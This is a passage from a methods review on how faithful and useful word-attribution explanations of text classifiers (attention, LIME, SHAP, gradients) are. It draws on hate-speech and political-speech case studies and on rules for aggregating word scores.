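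Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing. They also confirmed that a network with quite different attention can make nearly the same predictions on some tasks, and wrote that this should worry anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. In their view, whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the reader wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

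Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply showed that attention weights carry real information, which is a lower standard than giving a faithful explanation. Both sides agree that the weights alone don't guarantee a faithful explanation, so the reply does little to reassure a social scientist who wants to know whether a classifier measures incivility.

In the following years, some researchers tried to make attention weights more faithful explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposals such as training networks to concentrate their attention on fewer words and correcting the weights for the size of the numbers they multiply. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist.

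Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give a mathematical reason to agree with Bastings and Filippova. They analysed a classifier with a single layer of attention, in which a word's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by a second number that depends on the word and on the classifier's last layer. The second number can be negative or zero. For example, if "thanks" has an attention weight of 0.5 and a second number of −0.6, it contributes −0.3 to the incivility score. If "idiot" has a weight of 0.2 and a second number of 2, it contributes +0.4. A picture of the attention weights would highlight "thanks" without showing that it lowered the incivility score. They proved that gradients and LIME scores both include the second number, unlike attention weights.

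Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover a single layer and may not extend to deeper networks. Full transformers are probably harder to explain by attention because they mix information between words in every layer. BERT also has twelve parallel sets of attention weights in each of its twelve layers, so a researcher has to combine 144 sets into one explanation. Lopardo and colleagues show that averaging the parallel sets can give a very different explanation from taking their maximum.

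Attention may still be informative for other questions. Lopardo and colleagues cite studies in which BERT's attention reflected grammatical features such as parts of speech, and a 2022 review concluding that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task. They saw no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute when they wrote.

Work from 2026 is similarly cautious about the weights. Zia and Malik list attention as one of the standard families of explanation methods and say it is especially common in language processing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to, another question about negation. Where most of the failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 percent when it obeyed, and "Do not" received 0.6 percent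 in both cases, so the weights did not distinguish failures from successes. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, which shows where information can flow but not whether the model uses it.

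## Tests of whether word scores are accurate and useful

Nobody has a correct list of the words that a transformer relied on for a given label, so researchers test word scores indirectly. They delete the high-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes, compare those words with the ones people marked as important, or show the scores to people and record how they respond. The same scores can do well on one test and badly on another.

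### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two usual measures of faithfulness come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Both take the few highest-scoring words of a text, called the rationale, and measure how deletions change p, the probability of the predicted label:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale alone)

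High comprehensiveness means the label depended on the rationale. Low sufficiency is better because it means the rationale alone produces about the same prediction as the whole text.

Suppose that an incivility classifier gives these probabilities to a comment and to parts of it:

| Text | Probability of "uncivil" |
|---|---|
| "You are a liar, a crook and an idiot" | 0.95 |
| without "you" and "idiot" | 0.85 |
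| "you idiot" | 0.95 |
| without "crook" and "idiot" | 0.70 |
| "crook idiot" | 0.80 |

A method that highlights "you" and "idiot" has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0. A method that highlights "crook" and "idiot" has scores of 0.25 and 0.15. The second method is more faithful by comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and the first is more faithful by sufficiency, where lower is better.

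Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between either of them and a third, infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the size of the change in the classifier's output. They don't regard this as measurement error. Highlighted words could mean "the label depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the label", and for a social scientist the choice between these meanings follows from the research question. Someone who suspects that the word "Islam" alone triggers a toxic label should look at sufficiency, while someone who wants to know whether a speech would still count as uncivil without its one insult should look at comprehensiveness.

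Other measures can also disagree. *DeepFaith* (2025) scores explanation methods on ten measures. For a recurrent network that classifies film reviews, LIME did better than one-at-a-time deletion on a test that restores the highest-scoring words first and checks how fast the prediction recovers (0.890 against 0.832). It did much worse on a test that removes those words first, where lower is better (0.551 against 0.199). Researchers who report a single faithfulness score may therefore have picked, knowingly or not, the measure that favours their method.

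### Predictions on mutilated texts

Like LIME and SHAP, both of the usual measures have the weakness of relying on the classifier's output for texts with words removed. This affects sufficiency more, because the classifier has to label only a handful of loose words. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) cites Feng and colleagues, who found that classifiers can remain confident after most of a text is removed, even when the remaining words look like nonsense to people. In that case, a good sufficiency score reveals little about why the classifier labelled the whole text as it did.

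Deleting high-scoring words should be compared with deleting the same number of randomly chosen words, which damages the text about as much. If the classifier's confidence in its label drops more when the high-scoring words are deleted, the difference is better evidence that those words mattered than the total drop.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, counting scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of deletions or other changes and the classifier was trained on texts with changes of that kind. Most fine-tuned classifiers would fail this requirement because researchers train them on complete comments. A researcher could meet it by adding comments with missing words to the training data, but would then be explaining a slightly different classifier.

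### Nine sets of scores on three tasks

Atanasova and colleagues compared the main families of methods on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of tweets, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. For each task they trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, five times each from different random starting points. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring words first, a tenth of the text at a time, and calculated the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. A smaller area means that performance fell sooner, so the scores had identified important words. The table shows some of the results for BERT.

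| Word scores | Tweets | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 56.5 | 49.3 | 56.1 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 53.0 | 65.8 | 56.1 |
| One word removed at a time | 52.2 | 69.0 | 55.2 |
| LIME | 42.2 | 59.0 | 48.1 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 55.5 | 64.5 | 57.0 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.0 | 50.2 | 37.1 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that methods based on gradients work best. These methods also take much less computation than LIME or Shapley values. However, the methods in the last two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how the program turns the hundreds of numbers for each word into one score. Averaging the numbers gave scores no better than random numbers, while the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) gave the best scores for tweets and sentence pairs. A researcher who uses a software package's default may not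 know which of the two it applies.

The L2 norm is never negative, so it shows how strongly a word affected the prediction but not in which direction. A social scientist can't use these scores to learn whether "but" makes a comment look more or less complex.

On film reviews, none of the methods did clearly better than random numbers. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because the reviews were long, averaging 835 words or word pieces compared with about 20 for the tweets. Reviewers may also repeat their verdict so often that masking a few words changes little. Good results on tweets therefore don't justify using word scores on parliamentary speeches or long news articles.

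The same study compared the scores with the words that people had marked as the reason for each label. BERT was the most accurate network on all three tasks. Its best explanations also matched the marked words most closely on film reviews and sentence pairs, but on tweets those of the less accurate convolutional network matched better (0.816 against 0.774, where 1 means that every marked word outranks every unmarked one). Random scores reached 0.573 on tweets because people had marked about half of each tweet. Scores that did well on faithfulness did not always match the marked words well, so Atanasova and colleagues warn against using agreement with people as a test of faithfulness.

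### Marked words in hate speech

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain*, the dataset that researchers use most often to compare explanations of hate-speech labels with human ones. They collected 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, by searching for words from existing lists. Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority choice became the reference label. Mathew and colleagues dropped the 919 posts on which all three disagreed. For each hateful or offensive post, two or three workers then marked the words that could justify the label. They marked 5.5 words on average, in posts that averaged 23 words.

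The people who made the marks weren't always the workers who had chosen the label, so some marks show what one person thought would justify another's decision. Even when the same person did both, the marks are a justification given after the fact.

Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers, some on the labels alone and some with an extra penalty when the network's attention differed from the marked words. They took the five highest-scoring words as each classifier's rationale. The table shows the results with LIME scores.

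| Classifier | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Word F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.627 | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| The same, trained on marked words | 0.629 | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, trained on marked words | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

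The negative sufficiencies mean that the older networks were more confident about five loose words than about the whole post.

Mathew and colleagues found that the most accurate classifier, BERT trained on marked words, did poorly on agreement with people, and they conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to choose a classifier. The evidence for this disagreement is weaker than it sounds because it comes mainly from IOU F1, which counts a match only if the words selected by both the person and the classifier make up more than half of the words selected by either. If each selects five words and they share three, the share is 3 ÷ 7, or 43 percent, which counts as no match. Word F1 gives credit for each shared word and would be 0.6. By word F1, BERT's selections match people's more closely than the older networks' selections do.

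Training BERT on people's reasons made it slightly more accurate and its LIME scores more comprehensive, but, oddly, its rationales matched the marked words slightly less. The training also reduced bias against posts that mention groups such as Muslims or women, by Mathew and colleagues' measures. The reduced bias may be more valuable to social scientists, since such bias distorts comparisons between groups.

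### Training classifiers to use people's words

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured how much accuracy a researcher has to give up for more plausible explanations. They trained the classifier on the marked words alone as well as on the whole text, rewarding it for assigning the right label to the marked words and penalising it for assigning that label to randomly chosen words from the same text. They trained about 30 versions, with different weights on this goal relative to ordinary accuracy.

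DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, started at 84.8 percent accuracy on hateful and normal posts from HateXplain, and the selected version lost 0.8 points. Its agreement with the marked words, measured by how well LIME scores ranked them above the other words, rose by 1.1 points. A classifier based on word counts lost 9.35 points of accuracy and gained 6.96 points of agreement. On a dataset of tweet sentiment, accuracy rose slightly along with agreement in all three classifiers tested, so the trade-off does not always occur.

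These gains are small, and Resck and colleagues picked the versions by hand from results on the test data, which makes them look somewhat better than they would on new texts. Sufficiency improved by 0.25 for DistilBERT, while comprehensiveness fell by 0.03. Much of the improvement in sufficiency probably follows directly from the training, which included texts that consisted only of marked words, because sufficiency measures how the classifier handles such texts.

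Resck and colleagues also answer Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection that developers should not pursue plausibility because it can lead to convincing but false justifications. They say they changed the classifier and left the explanation method alone, so the explanations became more plausible because the classifier's behaviour changed. This reply is reasonable if the scores are faithful, but a modest gain in sufficiency can't establish that they are. Resck and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone, arguing that the marked words already record human judgement.

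Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human rationales look smaller. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains BERT to predict the label and match its attention to the marked words, a method called SRA. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares SRA with other methods under one protocol. On HateXplain, SRA had an accuracy of 0.696 and an IOU F1 of 0.539, while the original BERT trained on marked words had 0.698 and 0.120 with its rationale taken from attention. On HateBRXplain, a dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, SRA had an accuracy of 0.904 and an IOU F1 of 0.716, while the most accurate method had 0.918 and 0.347.

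These plausibility scores come from the same attention weights that SRA's training pushes towards the marked words, so they measure something SRA was trained to produce. On the English posts, comprehensiveness was no higher than with the original method (0.417 against 0.424), so the classifier's label doesn't depend more on the highlighted words, even though its attention looks much more like a person's marks. On the Brazilian comments, SRA's comprehensiveness was higher, at 0.454 against 0.190 for the most accurate method.

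Muscato and colleagues also used softer versions of both faithfulness measures, which alter words in proportion to their attention weights instead of keeping or deleting them. MRP, a method that first trains the network to predict which words people marked, had worse sufficiency than SRA on the English posts by the ordinary measure (0.067 against −0.013) but better sufficiency by the soft one (0.145 against 0.283). A version of SRA trained towards randomly sampled words had the highest IOU F1 on the English posts, at 0.557. Because training towards random words gave the highest score, and each method was run from only one random starting point, small differences between these classifiers mean little.

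A deeper problem is that coders disagree about which words to mark. Muscato and colleagues give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the words marked in HateXplain and 0.62 for those marked by two experts in the Brazilian comments. A majority vote hides this disagreement and presents one set of words as the correct explanation. Muscato and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers on the share of coders who marked each word. They report that this generally improved classification and explanations, though several of the best scores in their comparison came from classifiers trained on majority votes.

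Some of the reference labels are also doubtful. SRA's predictions differed from 597 of the 1,922 labels in its HateXplain test data. Two researchers with a background in hate-speech detection reviewed those cases and judged 335 of the reference labels questionable, including "normal" labels on posts that insulted a group. Because they reviewed only those cases, they could not have found bad labels that the classifier had reproduced. When a classifier's reason differs from the coders' reason, the classifier's may sometimes be better.

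Coders have since marked words in hate-speech data in other languages. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists datasets in Vietnamese, Persian, and English mixed with Tamil or Kannada, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds Hindi and Telugu. Researchers can use these datasets to compare word scores with coders' marks outside English, but such comparisons can test only plausibility.

### Six experts and their own articles

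None of these tests shows whether word scores help a researcher who has to decide if a label is right. Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018), in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, studied this question with people who knew the data. A Swedish research project on media had hired coders to sort news articles into 15 topics. Löfström and colleagues took 178 of these articles, 89 labelled politics and 89 labelled social issues, and represented each by the words it contained. They then labelled each article with a random forest trained on the other 177.

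The forest labeled 74 percent of the articles correctly. It correctly labeled 88 percent of the articles on social issues but only 60 percent of those on politics, and it put 64 percent of all articles under social issues. A researcher who counted its labels would have concluded that the press wrote much less about politics than it did. For 36 percent of the articles, the forest gave each topic a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It labeled only 53 percent of these correctly, compared with 85 percent of the rest.

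This suggested a way to save money. The program would label the articles it classified with high confidence, and coders would label the others with the help of highlighted words. The word scores came from leave-one-out, and the program displayed at most ten words for each topic.

Löfström and colleagues sent six articles to six experts. Three were senior researchers in media studies who ran projects with hand-coded data, including the project that supplied the articles, and one of them had written the coding instructions. The other three worked with data analysis at a Swedish media company. Each topic had one article that the forest confidently labelled correctly, one that it confidently mislabelled, and one with a probability near 0.5. The experts saw the text with the important words highlighted, the list of words and the probabilities. They also saw the forest's label for all but the two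 uncertain articles. They explained their judgements in their own words.

| Articles | Matched the reference label | Chose the other label | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled by the forest | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Mislabelled by the forest | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The experts also judged whether the forest's label was correct. They said yes in 10 of 12 judgements on the correctly labelled articles, and in 7 of 12 on the mislabelled ones, with one more "partly". Many complained that the highlighted words were insignificant, but several still used those words to justify the label. Löfström and colleagues warn that an explanation can influence the coding process by leading people to accept a wrong label. They cite psychological research in which irrelevant additions made explanations more convincing, an effect that shrinks with expertise but doesn't disappear.

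The published answers to the mislabelled articles are hard to reconcile with the experts' comments. The table lists one article as being about social issues and mislabelled as politics, yet an expert commented that the prediction of social issues was understandable. Other comments also make more sense if the forest chose the opposite label from the one listed. If the table swapped the reference labels of these two articles, the experts matched the reference label only 5 times and the forest's wrong label 7 times. That would fit Löfström and colleagues' statement that the experts mostly ended up agreeing with the prediction, and would make their warning more serious.

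Even so, the study can't show that explanations persuade people. The 7 in 12 figure comes from six people and two articles, and the forest's confident mistakes were probably on articles that are hard for anyone to classify. No group judged the same articles without highlighted words, so nobody knows how many experts would have agreed with the wrong label after seeing only the text, or the text and the label. The experts may have trusted the probability, which was above 0.8, more than the words. Löfström and colleagues call the results indicative and note that only a third of the articles in the questionnaire had a correct, confident label.

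The experts' complaints about the words may be partly due to leave-one-out. Several experts based their decisions on words that the program had not listed, such as "kommunstyrelsen" (municipal government), even though this word had one of the highest average scores for politics in the forests as a whole. Leave-one-out undervalues repeated signals, which are common in articles of several hundred words. The program also omitted words whose removal changed the probability by less than 0.01, so the list was sometimes very short.

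In a separate survey, 24 people from a Facebook group for adults who consider themselves gifted saw the 28 words with the highest average scores, 14 for each topic, and assigned each to a topic. The majority chose the same topic as the forest for 22 words and the other topic for 6. Of the words that the forest linked to politics, everyone assigned "parti" (party) to that topic, but only 16 percent did so for "ljus" (light) and 32 percent for "Japan".

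The scores for those six words may still be accurate, because the survey measured plausibility. A forest trained on 177 articles can easily pick up an accidental link between "light" and politics, and a faithful explanation would list "light". Löfström and colleagues expect a larger set of articles to remove many such words. For a researcher checking validity, the implausible words are the useful part of the list, because they show where the classifier relies on something outside the construct.

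### Highlighting words at random

Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, tested whether people can tell real word scores from fake ones. They ran ten product and restaurant reviews through RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which labelled each one positive or negative. In five reviews they highlighted the five words with the largest gradients, and in the other five they highlighted random words from outside the top five. They asked 56 people whether the highlighted words in each review strongly supported the label.

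On average, the participants accepted 4.02 of the 5 real explanations (80 percent) and 2.59 of the 5 fake ones (52 percent), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they still accepted about half of the fake explanations, whose highlighted words had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a label and some highlighted words invent a connection between them.

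Rahimi and Jain's study has a larger sample than the Swedish one and a comparison that the Swedish one lacked, but it tests something different. Löfström and colleagues showed experts real word scores for labels that were sometimes wrong, whereas Rahimi and Jain showed fake scores for labels they assumed to be right, because RoBERTa was about 95 percent accurate on its test data. Some participants may have accepted a fake explanation because they agreed with the label. No participants saw the reviews without highlights, so this experiment, like the Swedish one, can't show whether highlighted words change people's minds about a label.

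An experiment could test whether highlighted words help coders or mislead them by randomly assigning coders to see the text alone, the text and the classifier's label, or the text, the label and the highlighted words. Some of the labels would have to be wrong. Comparing the second and third groups would then measure how much the words lead coders to accept wrong labels, and whether they help when the label is right. Until someone runs this experiment on political or social texts, a research team that wants independent reference labels should have its coders work without seeing the classifier's label or word scores.

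### When the plot garbles the words

User experiments also assume that people can read the explanation, but the SHAP and LIME plots in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew were garbled. Researchers who used those plots in an experiment would have measured how well people cope with garbled text but attributed the results to the explanation method.

Zia and Malik wrote an add-on that corrects the order and joining of the letters without changing any scores. With it, character-recognition software misread about 1 percent of the characters in Arabic and Persian labels, 14 percent in Hebrew and 36 percent in Urdu. The recognition software made about as many errors on larger, correctly drawn Urdu text, so it probably causes most of the remaining errors.

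The add-on still lays out the plot as a whole from left to right, so the label sits on the side a reader reaches last. It also draws the words as images, so screen readers can't read them. Zia and Malik tested only whether a machine could recognise the words. They write that a study with native speakers is still needed to show that the corrected plots are easier to understand.

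## From word scores to claims about political speech

Political scientists usually want to know how the left and the right speak, not why one speech got its label, and word scores seem to offer a way to find out. A researcher trains a classifier to predict a politician's party from a speech, calculates word scores for thousands of speeches, combines them into a list of the words that most strongly indicate each side, and reads the lists as a description of political language. Even if every score is accurate, the researcher still has to choose a rule for combining them and show that the words the classifier relied on also characterise the people who used them.

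### How thousands of scores become one list

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns that word scores are hard to combine because each one explains a single decision. Suppose a classifier labels speeches left-wing or right-wing, and three words push it towards "right" whenever they occur. The words might be "also", "border", and the name of a village that one speaker mentioned once.

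| Word | Occurrences and scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 times at 0.02 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | nine times at 0.4, once at 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| C | once at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum ranks A first, the mean ranks C first and the maximum ranks B first. The sum measures a word's total contribution across all predictions, so it favours common words. The mean measures a word's average contribution when it occurs, so very rare words can rank highest. The maximum is a word's largest single contribution, so one speech can determine its rank. If B's tenth occurrence had scored 0.4 like the other nine, the maximum would also have ranked C first.

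Summing or averaging can also hide words that raise the scores of some speeches and lower those of others. If "budget" adds 0.5 to the score of half the speeches that contain it and subtracts 0.5 from the rest, its sum and mean are zero, and it drops off the list although the classifier relies on it heavily. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.5 and keeps the word on the list, but the list then no longer shows whether a word raises or lowers the score.

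Researchers often set a minimum frequency. If they drop every word that occurs in fewer than three speeches, C disappears and the mean ranks B first. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021) describes a stricter filter. Its team trained a transformer 100 times to recognise types of web text, such as how-to guides and opinion pieces, each time on a different random part of 38,760 documents. In each round, they averaged the Integrated Gradients scores of the top words in correctly labelled documents. They then kept only the words selected in a large share of the rounds, which left none for transcripts of spoken language.

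This filter removes accidents of training but not peculiarities of the collection. The top word for opinion pieces was "psalms", which was selected in 94 percent of the rounds, and "jeremiah" also made the list. The opinion pieces probably included many religious texts, so every large random part of the collection would have included some of them.

### Slovenian speeches about migration

In *XAI in Computational Linguistics* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Evkoski and Pollak (2023) used word lists to study how left-wing and right-wing members of the Slovenian parliament spoke about migration between 2014 and 2020. They kept every speech that contained at least one of 95 migration keywords, and labelled it left or right by the position Wikipedia gave for the speaker's party. This produced 2,974 speeches by 153 people, with 1,519 speeches labelled left and 1,455 labelled right.

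Their simplest classifier, a linear model with one weight for each word, word pair and three-word phrase, was also the most accurate, labelling 91.3 percent of the speeches correctly. SloBERTa, a relative of BERT trained only on Slovenian, reached 87.7 percent, and a multilingual BERT reached 81.9 percent. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

The linear classifier needs no combining rule, because each phrase has the same weight in every speech. Evkoski and Pollak list the twenty phrases with the largest weights on each side. The right's list includes "illegal", "illegal migrant" and "Christian", and the left's includes "refugee", "worker" and the word for the wire fence on the border. But party names or parts of them make up eight of the right's twenty phrases and four of the left's. The left's list also contains "grims", evidently because opponents often mentioned Branko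 Grims, a right-wing politician who opposed immigration and spoke on it more than anyone else in parliament.

Evkoski and Pollak calculated SHAP values for SloBERTa and ranked words by their maximum SHAP value, because the sum would have favoured common words. They left ranking by average for later work. The strongest right-wing words were two forms of "new", followed by three forms of "Slovenian". The strongest left-wing words included "presiding", "we work", "thank you" and "united". Two forms of "jokes" were also on the left-wing list, but a high value in a single speech could have been enough to rank them there.

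The linear classifier's phrases help explain the SHAP list. The classifier's top right-wing phrase is the name of a conservative party, New Slovenia, and its left-wing list includes the United Left. "New" and "united" are capitalised in the SHAP list, so they are probably the first halves of these names, which SHAP separated because it scores single words. "Slovenian" is also the first word in the names of two right-wing parties, the Slovenian Democratic Party and the Slovenian National Party.

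This weakens some of the paper's conclusions. Evkoski and Pollak write that left-wing members use concepts such as "people" and "unity", while right-wing members use concepts such as "nationality". In the published lists, "national" appears only in phrases from a party's name, "united" probably comes from another party's name, and "people" appears in neither list. The contrast between "refugee" and "illegal migrant" is better supported because it doesn't depend on names.

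### Marking passages in campaign advertisements

Jacobs-Harukawa (2022), in *Learning from Machines*, argues that researchers should mark the informative passages in the original texts instead of ranking words. His data were Facebook advertisements that volunteers collected for ProPublica through a browser plugin. He trained models related to BERT to identify which US presidential campaign placed an advertisement, and calculated Integrated Gradients scores. One classifier distinguished Donald Trump's advertisements from Joe Biden's (527 advertisements), another distinguished Bernie Sanders's from Elizabeth Warren's (829), and a third covered all eleven Democratic primary candidates in his data (3,165).

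He also produced a ranking for comparison. He rescaled the scores in each advertisement to add up to one, then averaged them for each word. Words that occur mostly in short advertisements rise in this ranking, because the average word gets 0.1 in a ten-word advertisement and 0.01 in a hundred-word one. Rescaling can also inflate scores when some are negative. If an advertisement's only scores are 0.5 and −0.4, their total is 0.1, and dividing by it turns them into 5 and −4.

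Jacobs-Harukawa compared his Integrated Gradients word rankings with two established rankings that need no neural network. Log-odds measure how much more likely one campaign is to use a word than the other. Fightin' Words, a method published in 2008, also accounts for how much evidence supports the difference. These two rankings correlated at about 0.86 for both pairs of candidates. The Integrated Gradients rankings correlated with them much more weakly, with absolute correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. Their top words still looked sensible, with "watch", "Saturday" and "official" for Trump and "Joe", "Donald" and "Barack" for Biden. The weak correlation could mean that the neural network found differences that word counts miss, or that its ranking is noisy. Jacobs-Harukawa acknowledges that diverging results need further validation.

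He argues for marking passages first because single words are ambiguous. For instance, few people would guess whether "mother" signals a Republican or a Democrat in a debate on abortion, though it is strongly Republican. If the program colours each word of an advertisement by its score, the researcher can read the word in its sentence and notice features that a word list leaves out, such as a punctuation mark or a series of humble phrases.

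One Biden advertisement asks for five dollars to help "defeat Donald Trump". The classifier that compared Biden with Trump gave the whole phrase a high score. The classifier that compared eleven Democrats still gave "Donald Trump" high scores but gave "defeat" a negative one, which pointed to one of Biden's rivals. Whether "defeat" counts as a typical Biden word therefore depends on which candidates he is compared with. Similarly, "wealthy" distinguishes Warren from the Democratic field but not from Sanders.

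To check the scores, Jacobs-Harukawa trained new classifiers on only the highlighted words. A classifier trained on the top-scoring tenth of each advertisement was at least as accurate as one trained on the full texts, while classifiers trained on the remaining words did worse. This shows that the highlighted words carry information about the campaign. It is weaker evidence that the scores are faithful to the original classifier, because the new classifiers might use the words differently. Political scientists may care more about the information in the words than about faithfulness.

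Reading marked texts takes longer than reading a list, so Jacobs-Harukawa suggests marking a random sample. He also says that the scores don't show why a phrase distinguishes a candidate. Explaining why "wealthy" fails to separate Sanders from Warren requires knowing that both campaigned against inequality.

### Policy words and everyday words in the Swedish parliament

Word lists for whole parties often fill up with words like "the" and "we". Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, developed a method for separating such words from political ones. They trained a Swedish BERT to tell speeches by the Social Democrats from speeches by the Moderates, the main party on the right. They first deleted most references to people and parties, because debaters constantly name their opponents, and dropped speeches of fewer than 50 words. Their method has four steps:

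1. Run LIME on 2,000 speeches that the classifier has not seen, and keep the ten highest-scoring words from each speech that it labels correctly.
2. Sort the words into two lists by the sign of their scores.
3. Rank each list, leaving out words that occur in only one or two speeches.
4. Show each top word with the twenty words before and after it.

For the third step they tried two rankings. One divides the sum of a word's LIME scores by the number of times the word occurs in all 2,000 speeches, including occurrences where it did not make the top ten. If "and" occurs 1,000 times and makes the top ten 50 times, with a score of 0.02 each time, its ranking score is 0.001. The Moderates' top words by this ranking included "left-wing government" and "benefits dependency", and the bottom words were "as" and "one". The Social Democrats' top word was "the deliberation", a term from parliamentary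 procedure, followed by "Moderate-led", which they had missed when deleting party names.

The other ranking uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these numbers vary most, which here ran from policy terms to everyday words. The ranking put "expenditure area" and "the budget bill" at the top for the Moderates. It doesn't use the LIME scores, so a high rank shows that a word sounds political and that the classifier used it at least a few times, but not that the classifier relied on it more than on other words.

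The algorithm by Ribeiro and colleagues that picks representative texts has the opposite bias, because it scores each word by the square root of its summed scores. Words A, B and C from the earlier example would score 4.5, 2.1 and 0.95, the same order as their sums. For the Swedish classifier, the algorithm first chose a speech whose ten explanatory words included "is", "the", "we" and "to".

This list is hard to interpret, but it may better reflect how the classifier works. Saynova and colleagues added up the positions of each speech's ten words on the scale from everyday to policy terms. Policy words dominated in only 211 of the 2,000 speeches, and the classifier labelled 88 percent of those correctly, compared with 79 percent of the others. Saynova explains in her thesis that a model can detect slight differences in how often parties use "the" and "and", whereas a person would look for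 a call to lower taxes. A list with policy words at the top is easier to interpret because it leaves out most of what the classifier relied on.

People find this task very hard. Two annotators who labelled 100 of the Swedish speeches were right 58 and 56 percent of the time, while the classifier reached 78 percent on its test data. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people who read short speeches from the US Congress guessed the party correctly 50.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance. A researcher therefore can't validate such a classifier by asking whether readers would have given the same label, and can't assume that voters notice the differences the classifier uses.

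### Two accurate classifiers with different explanations

Reyes (2026), in *AI Explainability in Classifying Political Speeches and Interviews*, studied an easier distinction, between American politicians' speeches and interviews. Most of the 1,089 texts were by presidents and vice-presidents. Linguists expect interviews to contain more interjections ("well"), personal pronouns and discourse markers ("so", "however"), and speeches to contain more nouns made from verbs ("globalization"). Reyes asked whether BERT relies on these features.

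One BERT model was trained on segments of the original texts and labelled 98.1 percent of the test segments correctly. Another, trained on a version in which a program had replaced names, places, dates and amounts with placeholders, labelled 97.4 percent correctly. For each model, Reyes calculated SHAP values and averaged their absolute values over the words belonging to each linguistic feature.

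In the first model, the average scores of all four features differed significantly between speeches and interviews. In the second, only the scores of personal pronouns did. The second model's highest-scoring words were fragments such as "contra", "ceptive" and "oche". Reyes suggests that the model relied on more abstract cues, or on parts of words, once it had lost the names. A simpler explanation may be that ranking by highest score favours words that had a strong effect once, such as the two halves of "contraceptive", which few speeches would mention.

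The two models gave nearly identical labels for the same speeches and interviews, but their explanations would lead a researcher to different conclusions about political language. Deleting names changes how a classifier works without changing how often politicians say "well". Reyes also counted the features without a classifier and found 0.11 interjections per sentence in interviews and 0.03 in speeches. These counts are much better evidence for a claim about how politicians talk than the SHAP values are, especially because absolute values don't show whether interjections pushed the label towards "interview".

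How texts are divided into training and test data also affects the explanation. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) describes a classifier that combines transformer features with information on an article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques. When the researchers divided the articles at random, the transformer features had the largest average SHAP values. When they tested the classifier on news sources it had not seen in training, the results were more mixed, and the researchers credit the other features with helping it classify articles from new sources.

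### What else can put a word on the list

Radford and Joseph's distinction between interpreting a model and explaining the social world applies to party classifiers. Saying that a classifier used a word to recognise right-wing speeches describes a program and a collection of texts. To go further and claim that politicians on the right speak this way, a researcher must rule out other reasons for the word's place on the list.

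Differences in topic are the most obvious of these. Suppose each side gives 1,000 speeches, and 300 of the right's and 100 of the left's are about immigration. The right then gives three quarters of the speeches on immigration, so a good classifier will treat "immigration" as a right-wing word even if both sides use it in the same way. The list would correctly show that the right raises the subject more often, which may be worth knowing, but it would not show what the right says about it.

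In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) found that their word-count classifier assigned a Social Democrat's speeches that mentioned immigration to a right-wing party, even when they favoured immigration. Evkoski and Pollak reduced the problem by studying only speeches about migration. But a single keyword was enough to include a speech, and the speeches averaged 855 words, so some may have been mainly about something else.

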